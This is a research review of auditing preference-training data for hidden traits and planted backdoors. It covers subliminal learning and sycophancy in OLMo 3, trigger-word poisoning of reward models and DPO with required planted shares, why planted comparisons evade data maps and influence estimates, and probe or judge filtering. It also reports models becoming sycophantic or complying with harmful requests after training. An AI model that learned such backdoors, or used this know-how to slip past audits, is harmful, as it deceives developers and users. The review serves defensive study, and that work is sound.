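The results for later training are harder to reconcile. In Blank's test, OLMo 3's rate barely changed during the final reinforcement learning stage. In Yang's test of agreement with the user's opinions, the same stage raised the score from 81.8% to 93.5%, far more than DPO did. The two tests probably measure different behaviors with different causes.

Yang and colleagues' finding of slightly more sycophancy in the chosen responses also conflicts with the other two studies, whose language-model judges found more in the rejected ones. Yang's highest-scoring datasets contained many cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the activation measure may partly reflect tone. The differences are so small that neither result is strong evidence.

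### How ordinary comparisons add up

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how a model can pick up a trait from data that never mention it. They treat each training example as a vector and each behaviour as a direction in the same space, which works because a language model's log-probabilities have an approximately linear structure. Most examples are unrelated to a given behaviour, but each still points very slightly towards or away from it. If enough of them point towards it, training on them produces the behaviour.

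A trait can be obvious in the trained model and almost undetectable in any one comparison. Suppose comparisons push the model towards a trait by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 comparisons, the expected total is 2, which is small next to chance variation of about 10. Over 100,000, the expected total is 2,000, against chance variation of about 316. Yet even a detector that measured every push exactly would separate one of these comparisons from a neutral one with an AUC of only about 0.506.

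Logit-linear selection, from the same work, tests this idea by keeping only the comparisons in an existing dataset that lean towards a chosen trait. The responses and labels are all genuine, and only the selection is biased. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that models trained on such subsets took on a different persona, or answered in a language that appeared nowhere in the data. A subset selected with one model also produced the effect in models with other architectures.

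Labels can carry a trait even when the responses are meaningless. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote lists of numbers, and a judge model instructed to love a particular animal picked which list to prefer. Preference training on these labels made the neutral model more likely to name that animal as its favourite, and training on the reversed labels made it less likely. No reviewer could call any of the labels wrong, because neither list is better than the other.

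The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. The judge and the student were copies of the same model, and the main experiment used the judge's internal probabilities instead of its written verdicts, so the effect might be much weaker with an ordinary language-model judge.

Keeping a model close to its starting point doesn't reliably prevent such effects. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that common methods for doing this often strengthened hidden traits. They also point out that some data once thought to be free of a trait contain subtle hints of it, which people and language-model judges can often spot. A search that finds no hints may therefore just not have been careful enough.

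### What an auditor can still detect

An auditor who can't find the comparisons that cause the fault can test the models that wrote the responses. For OLMo 3's GPT-judged data, Blank and colleagues averaged the source models' sycophancy rates separately for the chosen and rejected responses, weighting each model by how many of those responses it wrote. The log-ratio of the chosen average to the rejected average predicted the student's rate about as well as the log-ratio did for single pairs of models. Suppose one model wrote 60% of the chosen responses and has a sycophancy rate of 30%, while another wrote the rest and has a rate of 10%. The chosen average is 22%. If the rejected average is 11%, the log-ratio is 0.69, a sign that the data may teach sycophancy.

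This means testing a couple of dozen models instead of reading 260,000 comparisons. But the auditor needs to know which model wrote each response, and the published Tülu 3 data don't include that information. The auditor also has to decide in advance which traits to test for.

Holding out whole sources requires less knowledge of where the responses came from. For each source, the auditor trains a model without it, then compares the models' behaviour. For OLMo 3, the GPT-judged comparisons alone gave a rate of 21.1% and the delta-learning ones alone gave 38.1%, so two training runs were enough to show which half did more harm. The runs need to be large, because a pilot on 10,000 delta-learning comparisons would have raised the rate by less than 2 points, an increase that is easy to dismiss. Feng and colleagues likewise found that hidden traits transferred more strongly as the number of different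 examples grew.

Comparisons can also be grouped by kind of conversation instead of by source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that human preference data rewards agreement more in some kinds of conversation than in others. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of the more agreeable response was 7.8 points when little was at stake for the user and 16.3 when a lot was. In Anthropic-HH, the gap instead shrank from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes. The researchers suggest checking and reweighting whole categories of comparisons, which could correct a bias that can't be seen in any single label.

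All these checks need a suspected trait or a sensible way to divide the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method designed to work without either. SALVE searches for an instruction that makes the model agree with the dataset's labels as closely as possible, without changing the model's weights. It first learns the instruction as a list of numbers, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. The auditor gets a short description of what the dataset seems to teach.

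One test of SALVE used subsets of 25,000 comparisons that logit-linear selection had picked to encourage sycophancy or malice. One text that SALVE recovered included a promise to "only compliment you", followed by a digression about carbohydrates. A language model read each text and guessed how training on the data would change a model's behaviour. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs produced a text that usually led to a correct guess. Texts recovered from random comparisons almost never did.

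Hu and colleagues used only data built to carry a trait, and they warn that a single instruction may capture only a dataset's most obvious effect. In OLMo 3's data, that would probably be the difference in quality between a large model and a very small one. The instruction's wording can also mislead. Blank and colleagues found that telling a model it was "extremely sycophantic" hardly changed how often it abandoned correct answers, while telling it to yield to social pressure raised the rate from 22.6% to 38.6%. An auditor should treat a recovered instruction as a hypothesis and test the trained model for the behavior it describes.

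### Testing whether a fault is sparse

An audit that ranks individual comparisons assumes that a small share of them causes most of the fault. An auditor can test this by training one model without the highest-ranked comparisons and another without the same number chosen at random.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons cause a fault, and a detector ranks 800 of them in its top 5,000. Removing those 5,000 leaves 200 harmful comparisons, while removing 5,000 at random leaves about 950, so models trained on the two remaining datasets should behave differently. If the fault is spread evenly across all the comparisons, either removal leaves 95% of it, and the models should behave alike.

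A similar result from both removals can also mean that the detector is bad. The auditor can check this by running the detector on data with a known, sparse fault, much as the Tulu 2.5 result showed that logit-linear selection can work. Redundancy can hide a real difference too. If 75,000 comparisons are enough for the full effect, removing 60,000 from a much larger set may change little even when the detector has ranked them correctly. It therefore helps to train one model on only the top-ranked comparisons and another on a random sample of the same size that is too small to produce the full effect.

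Nobody seems to have run this test on OLMo 3's data with data maps or influence estimates. Data maps would probably show little, because the large model's responses are usually better and most labels should be easy to learn. Influence estimates might give thousands of comparisons small harmful scores, and then the total for each source would be more useful to an auditor than the ranking. If removing targeted examples keeps giving the same result as removing random ones, even with a detector that works elsewhere, the auditor would do better to replace one of the sources or change the training loss than to read further down the ranking.

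## Can these methods find comparisons planted by an attacker?

An attacker usually controls only a small part of a dataset. The harm therefore comes from particular comparisons, unlike the fault in OLMo 3's data, so an audit that ranks comparisons could find them.

Most research concerns backdoors. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word, to some prompts and labels those comparisons so that the model learns a different preference when the trigger appears. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

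### How few planted comparisons are enough

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest crowdworker on the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They added a trigger word to a random share of the prompts and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful response counted as chosen. They then measured how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer response higher.

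| Share of comparisons planted | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

The 0.5% in the second row is only 212 comparisons. If the trigger completely reversed the reward model's preferences, accuracy would be about 27%. At 0.5%, the trigger therefore mostly makes those preferences unreliable, while at 5% it reverses nearly all of them. Accuracy without the trigger doesn't fall.

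Corrupting the language model took more planted data. After PPO, it gave harmful answers to triggered prompts only when about 5% of the comparisons were planted, or 3% if they all concerned one topic. Rando and Tramèr think 5% is probably impractical for an attacker. That may be optimistic for a dataset like Anthropic-HH, where about 20 workers had at one stage produced 80% of the data, an average of 4% each.

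An attacker may need to plant fewer comparisons against DPO, because it has no separate reward model. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which planting 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to give a DPO-trained model a harmful backdoor. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on 22 models after editing 3% of the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH to mention a particular name. Averaged over four names, the trigger increased the share of responses containing the name by less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Without the trigger, the name's frequency changed by less than 3 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models.

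Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rises in proportion to the planted share. By their formula for Llama-3-8B and one company's name, the name appears in 0.06% of responses with no planted data, 0.25% with 1%, 4.5% with 3% and 79% with 5%. Nearly all of this increase comes after the planted share passes 3%, although they conclude that even a minimal amount of planted data can substantially change a model's behaviour.

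Training with rDPO, a noise-resistant loss, gave little protection. In another of their tests, the trigger lowered a reward model's rating of the answers by 30.0 points after ordinary DPO and by 28.6 after rDPO. That isn't surprising, since rDPO assumes that wrong labels are random.

It's unclear whether the share or the number of planted comparisons matters more. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that Souly and colleagues found a nearly constant number of planted examples was enough for an attack in pretraining, whatever the model's size, and saw a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning. If preference training works the same way, the share an attacker needs will shrink as datasets grow, and the precision of any detector will fall. Rando and Tramèr's results suggest instead that the share matters more. Two epochs of PPO with 3% planted exposed the model to more planted prompts than one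 epoch with 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor.

### Why planted comparisons can look easy

If an attacker swaps scattered labels without using a trigger, the swapped comparisons look the same during training as a careless annotator's mistakes. A data map should find them about as well as it finds other mislabelled comparisons.

A trigger can reverse this signature. Suppose a reward model has learned to prefer safer responses by a margin of 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. A comparison with a swapped label then has a margin of −1.39. A triggered comparison starts at the same value, but the model can also learn a weight v for preferring the harmful response when the trigger is present:

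margin = v − 1.39

Only planted comparisons contain the trigger, and they all push v upwards. Once v passes 1.39, the model predicts every planted label. If v reaches 5.39, the margin is +4 and the model gives the planted label a probability of 98%, so the planted comparisons look easier than most sound ones.

Held-out scoring doesn't solve this if the auditor splits the data at random, because both halves contain the trigger and each model learns it from its own half. Splitting the data by annotator might work better. If one person planted all the triggered comparisons, a model trained only on other people's labels would have a v of zero and give the planted comparisons a margin of −1.39, so they would look mislabelled again. This result is inferred from the formula, and splitting by annotator requires records of who labelled each comparison.

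Models trained with DPO can also learn a preference of this kind. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs on Anthropic-HH with 10% of the comparisons planted. The models learned the planted preference, but their responses to new prompts only partly reflected it. The result doesn't show whether the models learned it early in training.

Planted examples aren't always learned early. In the formula above, the total push on v depends on how many comparisons contain the trigger, so a rare trigger may be learned slowly. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024) found that models trained on code learned the trigger only after a critical point in training. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), 1% of 10,000 fine-tuning examples were planted. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of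 the planted examples, about as many as removing half at random would.

A planted comparison could therefore turn up almost anywhere on a data map. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.98 and 0.98 to the comparison's label at five checkpoints, the comparison has a confidence of 0.67 and a variability of 0.32. It would then be classed as ambiguous, with higher variability than pair B in the earlier example, even though the model ends up almost certain of the label.

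### Isolating what a model learns fastest

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) built a defence for image classifiers on the assumption that models learn planted examples early. They used each of nine published attacks to plant triggers in 10% of CIFAR-10. In every case, the average loss fell faster on the planted images than on the others, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs.

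Picking images by lowest loss alone gave mixed results. After 20 epochs of training with one of the simpler attacks, planted images made up 26% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss on CIFAR-10, 89% on a dataset of traffic signs and 21% on a subset of ImageNet. By then, the network had also fitted many of the clean images.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the training so that the model would not fit the clean images too closely. Whenever an image's loss falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. The loss of most clean images stays near that level, but the loss of planted images falls much faster and drops below it. With this change, the lowest-loss 1% consisted entirely of planted images on all three datasets. Recall was still at most 10%, because the attacker had planted 10% of the images and the method isolated only 1%.

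Deleting the isolated images and retraining left the attack's success rate at 100%, since nine tenths of the planted images remained in the training data. Training the network to raise its loss on the isolated images instead broke the link between the trigger and the label. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no drop in accuracy on ordinary images.

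These numbers come from image classification, and the method would need changes for preference data. A classifier with ten classes starts at a loss of about 2.30, but a reward model starts at 0.69. A loss limit of 0.5 would hold the model's probability for the preferred answer in sound comparisons at about 61%, which leaves little room to learn. Many sound comparisons are also very easy, such as those where a good answer beats gibberish, so an auditor who read only the comparisons with the lowest loss might find mostly these.

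### Detection before anything goes wrong

Published detection results on preference data are scarce, and the clearest concern images. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) studies preference pairs used to train reward models that judge generated images. Ranking the pairs by low margin gave an AUC of 0.670. But at a threshold that flagged 5% of the sound pairs, this ranking caught only 4.5% of the planted ones, slightly fewer than random flagging would. Ranking by a low reward for the chosen image caught 8.6% at the same threshold. Few planted pairs had unusually high rewards either, so searching both ends of the ranking didn't help.

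The AUC looks better than the detection rate because the planted pairs were mostly in the lower part of the ranking but seldom at the very bottom, where an auditor would look. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) found a similar problem with filters for planted documents in systems that retrieve text for a language model. Of 21 published evaluations, 12 did not report the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

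Results from supervised fine-tuning are not much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 planted examples among 5,040 sound ones, all about mathematics. In most settings, these methods found none of the planted examples. The best setting had a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%. Another reached 40% recall, but its precision was 2%, the same as flagging at random.

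The base rate matters here too. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for pairs of images and captions, caught 98.4% of planted pairs on average and wrongly flagged 5.4% of sound ones. At those rates, if 0.5% of a dataset were planted, as in Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, only about one flagged item in twelve would be planted. This may be acceptable if the developer deletes everything flagged, but a human reviewer would spend most of their time reading sound items. Rando and Tramèr point out that harmlessness data is supposed to contain harmful prompts, so content filters wouldn't narrow the search there.

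Checking groups of comparisons may work better than checking them one at a time. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) proposes using word counts to identify trigger words in fine-tuning data. An auditor could adapt this to preference data by measuring how often an independent judge agrees with the labels on prompts that share a rare word. Suppose the judge normally agrees 70% of the time and 212 prompts share such a word. The judge should agree with about 148 of those labels, with a standard deviation of about 7. If an attacker has swapped them all, the judge will agree with only about 64. That is more than 12 standard deviations below the expected number, even though no single comparison would prove tampering.

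This works only if the auditor thought to count the trigger and a judge would reject the planted labels. In PoisonBench's test with names, the edited response was usually still the better one, so a judge would have little reason to reject the label. An auditor who already suspects a particular word can easily check it by scoring the same comparisons with and without the word, as Rando and Tramèr did with their trigger, and seeing whether the reward model's preferences reverse.

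### Tracing back from a bad output

Influence estimates are weak at finding planted comparisons before an attack is discovered, because no trusted target set contains the unknown trigger. In the example above, training on the planted comparisons mainly changes the weight v, which has no effect on prompts without the trigger. Their influence on ordinary target comparisons is therefore close to zero.

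Once somebody has seen a bad output, the auditor can use that prompt and output as the target. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned language models on 5,000 examples, 5% of them planted, and started from a prompt that set off the backdoor. A method based on gradients of the model's internal representations found the planted examples with nearly 100% precision, while ordinary gradient methods did poorly.

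How the auditor measures the bad behaviour may explain part of this difference. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compared several measurements in another fine-tuning experiment. With TracIn, average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) was 0.481 using the loss on the response and 0.872 using the logit of the answer. With the logit, 94.7% of the top-ranked 5% of examples were planted, and removing the top 10% cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

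Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, showed that influence estimates can badly miss planted examples. They trained networks on 10,000 photos of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks learned from those zeros to classify every zero as an airplane. Yet none of the standard influence methods consistently ranked the planted zeros among the five most influential images for a new zero. The planted zeros' gradients had become tiny, as happens with memorised comparisons.

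Gradient-based influence scores can understate the effect of comparisons the model already fits well, because their gradients are small. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty and correct it by renormalisation, which divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. Suppose a planted comparison has a margin of +4, which scales its gradient by 0.018, and a cosine of 0.9 with the target's gradient. An ordinary comparison has a margin of 0, which scales its gradient by 0.5, and a cosine of 0.1. If the two are otherwise alike, the ordinary comparison scores 0.050 and the planted one 0.016, so the ordinary one appears about three times as influential. After renormalisation, the planted comparison scores 0.9 and the ordinary one 0.1.

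The main method is TracIn with renormalised gradients. Starting from one known target, it repeatedly removes the examples that most influence that target and retrains until the model classifies it correctly. In a sentiment dataset with 50 planted examples among about 67,000, it removed 99.6% of the planted examples and 0.02% of the clean ones, which implies that roughly 79% of the removed examples were planted. In two image experiments, it removed 87.6% and 65.1% of the planted images. With spoken digits, removing the examples linked to a single target cut the attack's overall success rate from 100% to 4.7%.

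Hammoudeh and Lowd also used influence to find the target. Because an attacked prediction depends heavily on a few training examples instead of slightly on many, they ranked test inputs by how far their largest influences stood out from the rest. The ranking was nearly perfect for three of the four attacks they tried. This method still requires at least one test input that contains the trigger. A developer's usage logs might contain one, since the attacker has to use the trigger at some point, but computing influences for every logged prompt would be slow.

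The method can also miss an attack when there are very few planted examples, when they make up a large share of the data (around 10%), or when they are no more influential than sound ones. All the experiments used classifiers, so the method's accuracy on preference comparisons is unknown.

### Planted features and natural ones

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can detect planted data without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained network then tended to predict "cat" when they added a hat to another picture. But ordinary data can produce the same effect without an attack. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball".

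The problem is at least as serious in preference data, because instructions work much like triggers. Prompts that contain "in one sentence" should consistently be paired with shorter chosen responses, and a model should learn this rule early and keep it. The only difference from a backdoor is that the developer wants the model to learn the rule. An auditor can use statistics to see that a phrase changes the model's preferences, but somebody still has to decide whether the phrase should have that effect.

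Every defence therefore assumes something about the attack, such as that the trigger is small or that planted examples look unusual inside the network. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better backdoor than the planted one.

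To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers for each of eight attacks, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10. Their detector's AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. In one case, a strength estimate had an AUC of only 0.61 because the models learned the trigger completely from half of the planted images, so adding more changed nothing. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% raised the AUC to 0.99. Training a large reward model this many times would be prohibitively expensive.

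Planted examples can also depend on the clean data around them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of planted examples could fail to create a backdoor when a model trained on them alone, yet create one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show the model how to behave without the trigger, which helps it learn that the planted behavior depends on the trigger. Their evidence comes from fine-tuned language models and an image classifier. If preference training behaves the same way, an auditor can't rule out a backdoor in a suspicious set of comparisons just because training on them alone doesn't produce one. A safer test is to retrain on the full dataset without the suspicious set, then try the suspected trigger on both the original and retrained models.

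## Do activation probes and language-model judges find faults better?

Influence methods compare gradients, activation probes compare the internal activations a model computes while reading a text, and language-model judges read the text and score it. Min and colleagues found that influence beat two judges from 2024 at finding labels flipped towards sycophancy. Since then, probes and judges have mostly beaten gradient methods on harmful content, but all three do poorly on traits spread over a whole dataset.

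### Building a probe from two checkpoints

Probes of this kind grew out of persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then subtracts the second group's average activations from the first's. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to pick out fine-tuning examples that would teach a trait.

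Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, extended this to DPO. They start from a behaviour that changed during training, and use one checkpoint saved just before DPO and another saved just after it. Their method has four steps:

1. Find prompts on which the two checkpoints respond differently.
2. Run both responses through the earlier checkpoint and average the activations over each response. Subtract the earlier checkpoint's response from the later one's, then average the result over all the prompts. This is the probe.
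3. For every comparison in the dataset, run the chosen and rejected responses through the earlier checkpoint too, and subtract the rejected one's average activations from the chosen one's.
4. Rank the comparisons by cosine similarity with the probe, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by both of their lengths.

Suppose activations had only two directions, one for complying with harmful requests and one for length. The later checkpoint complies more and writes longer responses, so the probe is (0.8, 0.6). If a comparison's chosen response complies and its rejected response refuses at the same length, its vector might be (2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the probe. Swapping the label changes this to −0.8. But a harmless comparison whose chosen response is only longer, with a vector of (0, 3), still scores 0.6. Any consistent difference between the two checkpoints'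 responses affects the probe, even if it is unrelated to the behaviour.

Xiao and Aranguri checked for this by adding the probe to the earlier checkpoint's activations while it generated text. The model began to comply with harmful requests under the same conditions as the later checkpoint did, so the probe had captured the right behaviour, at least in part.

### The test on OLMo 2

The behaviour they studied arose by accident. OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 3, refused certain harmful requests before and after DPO, but after DPO it often complied if the user added an instruction about format. One prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. With "(no more than 50 words)" added, the model complied in 95 of 100 attempts after DPO and in none before.

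Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful prompts and built the probe from the 150 that showed this pattern most cleanly. They then used it to rank all 378,000 comparisons in the DPO dataset. The comparisons near the top contained harmful or crude requests, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The comparisons at the bottom contained similar requests with the labels reversed.

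Removing the 30,000 comparisons that the probe ranked highest and repeating DPO reduced harmful responses by 63% on 120 test prompts taken from real conversations. Two other rankings produced smaller reductions. One used a version of LESS, the gradient method, adapted to DPO, and the other used the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the two responses in each comparison. At the smallest removal size, though, both reduced harmful responses more than the probe did. An auditor who can only read a short list might therefore do better with a judge, although the probe cost about a tenth as much to run.

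The judge was at a disadvantage because its instructions mentioned toxicity but not formatting. A second version that covered both did no better. GPT-5-mini also graded the retrained models' answers, and any bias from this should have favoured the judge's ranking.

Swapping the labels of the same 30,000 comparisons reduced harmful responses by 78%. Xiao and Aranguri suggest this means many of the labels were wrong, which is plausible for the worst examples, but the result doesn't establish it. Swapping should reduce compliance more than removal even if the original labels were defensible, because a swapped comparison trains the model to refuse and a removed one doesn't train it at all. Some of the labels probably were defensible, since many people see nothing wrong with a satirical poem. Both swapping and removal made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and swapping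 also slightly lowered its maths score.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing the responses of entire source models. A pool of 20 language models had written the responses, and Xiao and Aranguri dropped every comparison that included a response from any of four of them. If all 20 contributed equally, this removed about 37% of the data, compared with 8% in the other tests, so the reductions aren't directly comparable. The best set of four came from a variant of the plain probe that measures a comparison's similarity to each of the 150 prompts' vectors separately and keeps the highest value.

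### Where filtering failed

The same kind of probe failed on OLMo 3's sycophancy, which didn't seem to come from any small group of comparisons. Rosser and Lee (2026) found in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that such failures may be common. They studied supervised fine-tuning data, in which each document contains one response instead of two.

They first tested their methods on a mixture in which the bad documents were known. It contained 6,000 documents of reckless financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones. Training on the reckless advice makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. Each method removed 6,000 documents, the same as the number of bad ones, so its precision and recall are equal.

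| Method | Share of bad documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which scored each document against a rubric. The probe was a classifier trained on the activations of responses written to score very high or very low on the same rubric. The activation-shift method, modelled on Goodfire's, compared how training changed the activations on each document with how it changed them on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

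EK-FAC found slightly more bad documents than the activation-shift method, but the model retrained after EK-FAC's removals misbehaved twice as often. Some bad documents evidently do much more harm than others, so recall alone doesn't predict how the retrained model will behave. The test was also easier than most real audits, because half the documents were bad.

Rosser and Lee then studied seven behaviours that appeared when they fine-tuned OLMo 3 on ordinary data. The model used more bold text, presented both sides of an issue, cited ethical frameworks, leaned liberal, gave answers friendly to the Chinese government, told users that their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared it with one retrained after removing documents at random.

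For most behaviours, no method clearly beat random removal. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents didn't stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" along with a word like "feelings". The probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks came from a training run that had barely turned the model into an assistant and that scored low on every other behaviour too.

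Refusal was the exception. Removing the documents picked by either the probe or the judge reduced it much more than removing random ones. Rosser and Lee also trained a model only on coding problems, and it didn't learn to refuse. When they added back the documents that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal, the behaviour returned. This is good evidence that those documents taught the model to refuse.

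The other six behaviours appeared even in models trained only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Each document may teach a little of the behaviour, as in OLMo 3's preference data, or the model may have learned the behaviours earlier, as part of a general assistant character that almost any fine-tuning on chat data brings out.

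They think there is some evidence for the second explanation. OLMo 3 had already gone through a "mid-training" stage that included a lot of instruction-following and reasoning data. When they began the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," its answers moved towards the fine-tuned model's on all behaviours except refusal. They also retested two behaviours starting from a checkpoint before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for telling users that their feelings are valid, but less well than they had expected.

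Rosser and Lee trained LoRA weights on only about 25,000 documents, 1% of the full dataset. Their fine-tuned model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model, so changes in its behaviour are harder to interpret. The judge's instructions may also have hurt its performance. Rosser and Lee told it to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, which seems a roundabout way to find documents that tell people their feelings are valid. But the same instructions worked very well on the financial advice.

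Readers objected to the study's title, which one called mildly misleading. In the discussion, one of the researchers agreed that the work provides no evidence about filtering pretraining data. Another reader questioned Rosser and Lee's finding that deleting bold markers from training documents did not reduce how often the model used bold. The reader's quick test, run with Claude's help, suggested that removing bold from the right documents does reduce it. The reader also found that the model already used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original study, perhaps because the questions were different. If so, fine-tuning had a much smaller effect for filtering to remove.

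The study and the OLMo 2 experiment agree more than their titles suggest. Both succeeded on refusal, where an identifiable group of examples shows the model refusing or complying. Neither shows that a probe can remove a habit that most of the data supports.

### Influence on a trait

Influence estimates usually need target examples, and they can pick up the wrong properties of those examples. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the case of a fine-tuned model's violent answer about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. An ordinary influence estimate traced it to training documents about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Their alternative keeps the influence formula but replaces the target loss with the strength of a trait in the model's activations:

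influence on the trait = −∇(v · a) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Here v is the trait's direction, such as a persona vector, and a is the model's activation on a test prompt. A positive value means giving the example more weight would strengthen the trait.

Computing this takes about as long as an ordinary influence estimate. Kowal and colleagues therefore simplify it by treating H and another large matrix, which describes how the weights affect the activations, as the identity. After one more approximation, this leaves

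projection difference = v · (a(training response) − a(model's own response))

which is the score that Chen and colleagues used with persona vectors. The score is high if the training response shows more of the trait than the model's current response does. Xiao and Aranguri's score has nearly the same form, with the rejected response in place of the model's own. Their probe can therefore be seen as a very rough influence estimate. A still simpler version, the vector filter, drops the model's own response and keeps only v · a(training response).

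The researchers tested all of these on four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. They ranked the examples, removed the worst, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and measured how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The simpler scores did well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resembled the behaviour being measured. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths errors, presumably because they don't resemble evil answers.

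For sycophancy, Concept Influence and the projection difference both beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset, and the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own response helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic. An example teaches more sycophancy only if it is more sycophantic than what the model would have written.

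They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised a model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. All of these evil scores are very low, so the more striking result is the benchmark score, which suggests that most of the data was redundant for improving it.

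### Safe answers to harmful prompts

A refusal to help build a bomb and instructions for building one follow the same prompt and share many of the same words. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, measured how much this similarity reduces the accuracy of different detectors. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the test after adding examples of harmful prompts with safe responses. The table gives each detector's average precision. All of them use an 8-billion-parameter Llama model except the two safety classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise harmful content. Random ranking would score below 0.01.

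| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity, cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient similarity, dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

Comparing activations was almost perfect until the test included safe responses that were easy to mistake for unsafe ones. The classifiers' scores hardly changed when these were added. EK-FAC was too demanding to run on the 8-billion-parameter model, but on a smaller Llama model its score fell from 0.609 to 0.334 with the added responses. Not every classifier is reliable, though, since OpenAI's moderation tool scored only 0.269 on the easier test without them.

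Probes may separate a prompt's topic from the response's behavior more easily in preference data. The benchmark's examples have only one response each, so a similarity score mixes the two. In a comparison, both responses share the prompt, so subtracting one from the other should remove much of the topic. Xiao and Aranguri's ranking is consistent with this, since it put harmful prompts at the top when the chosen response complied and at the bottom when it refused. Nobody seems to have tested this on a preference version of the benchmark.

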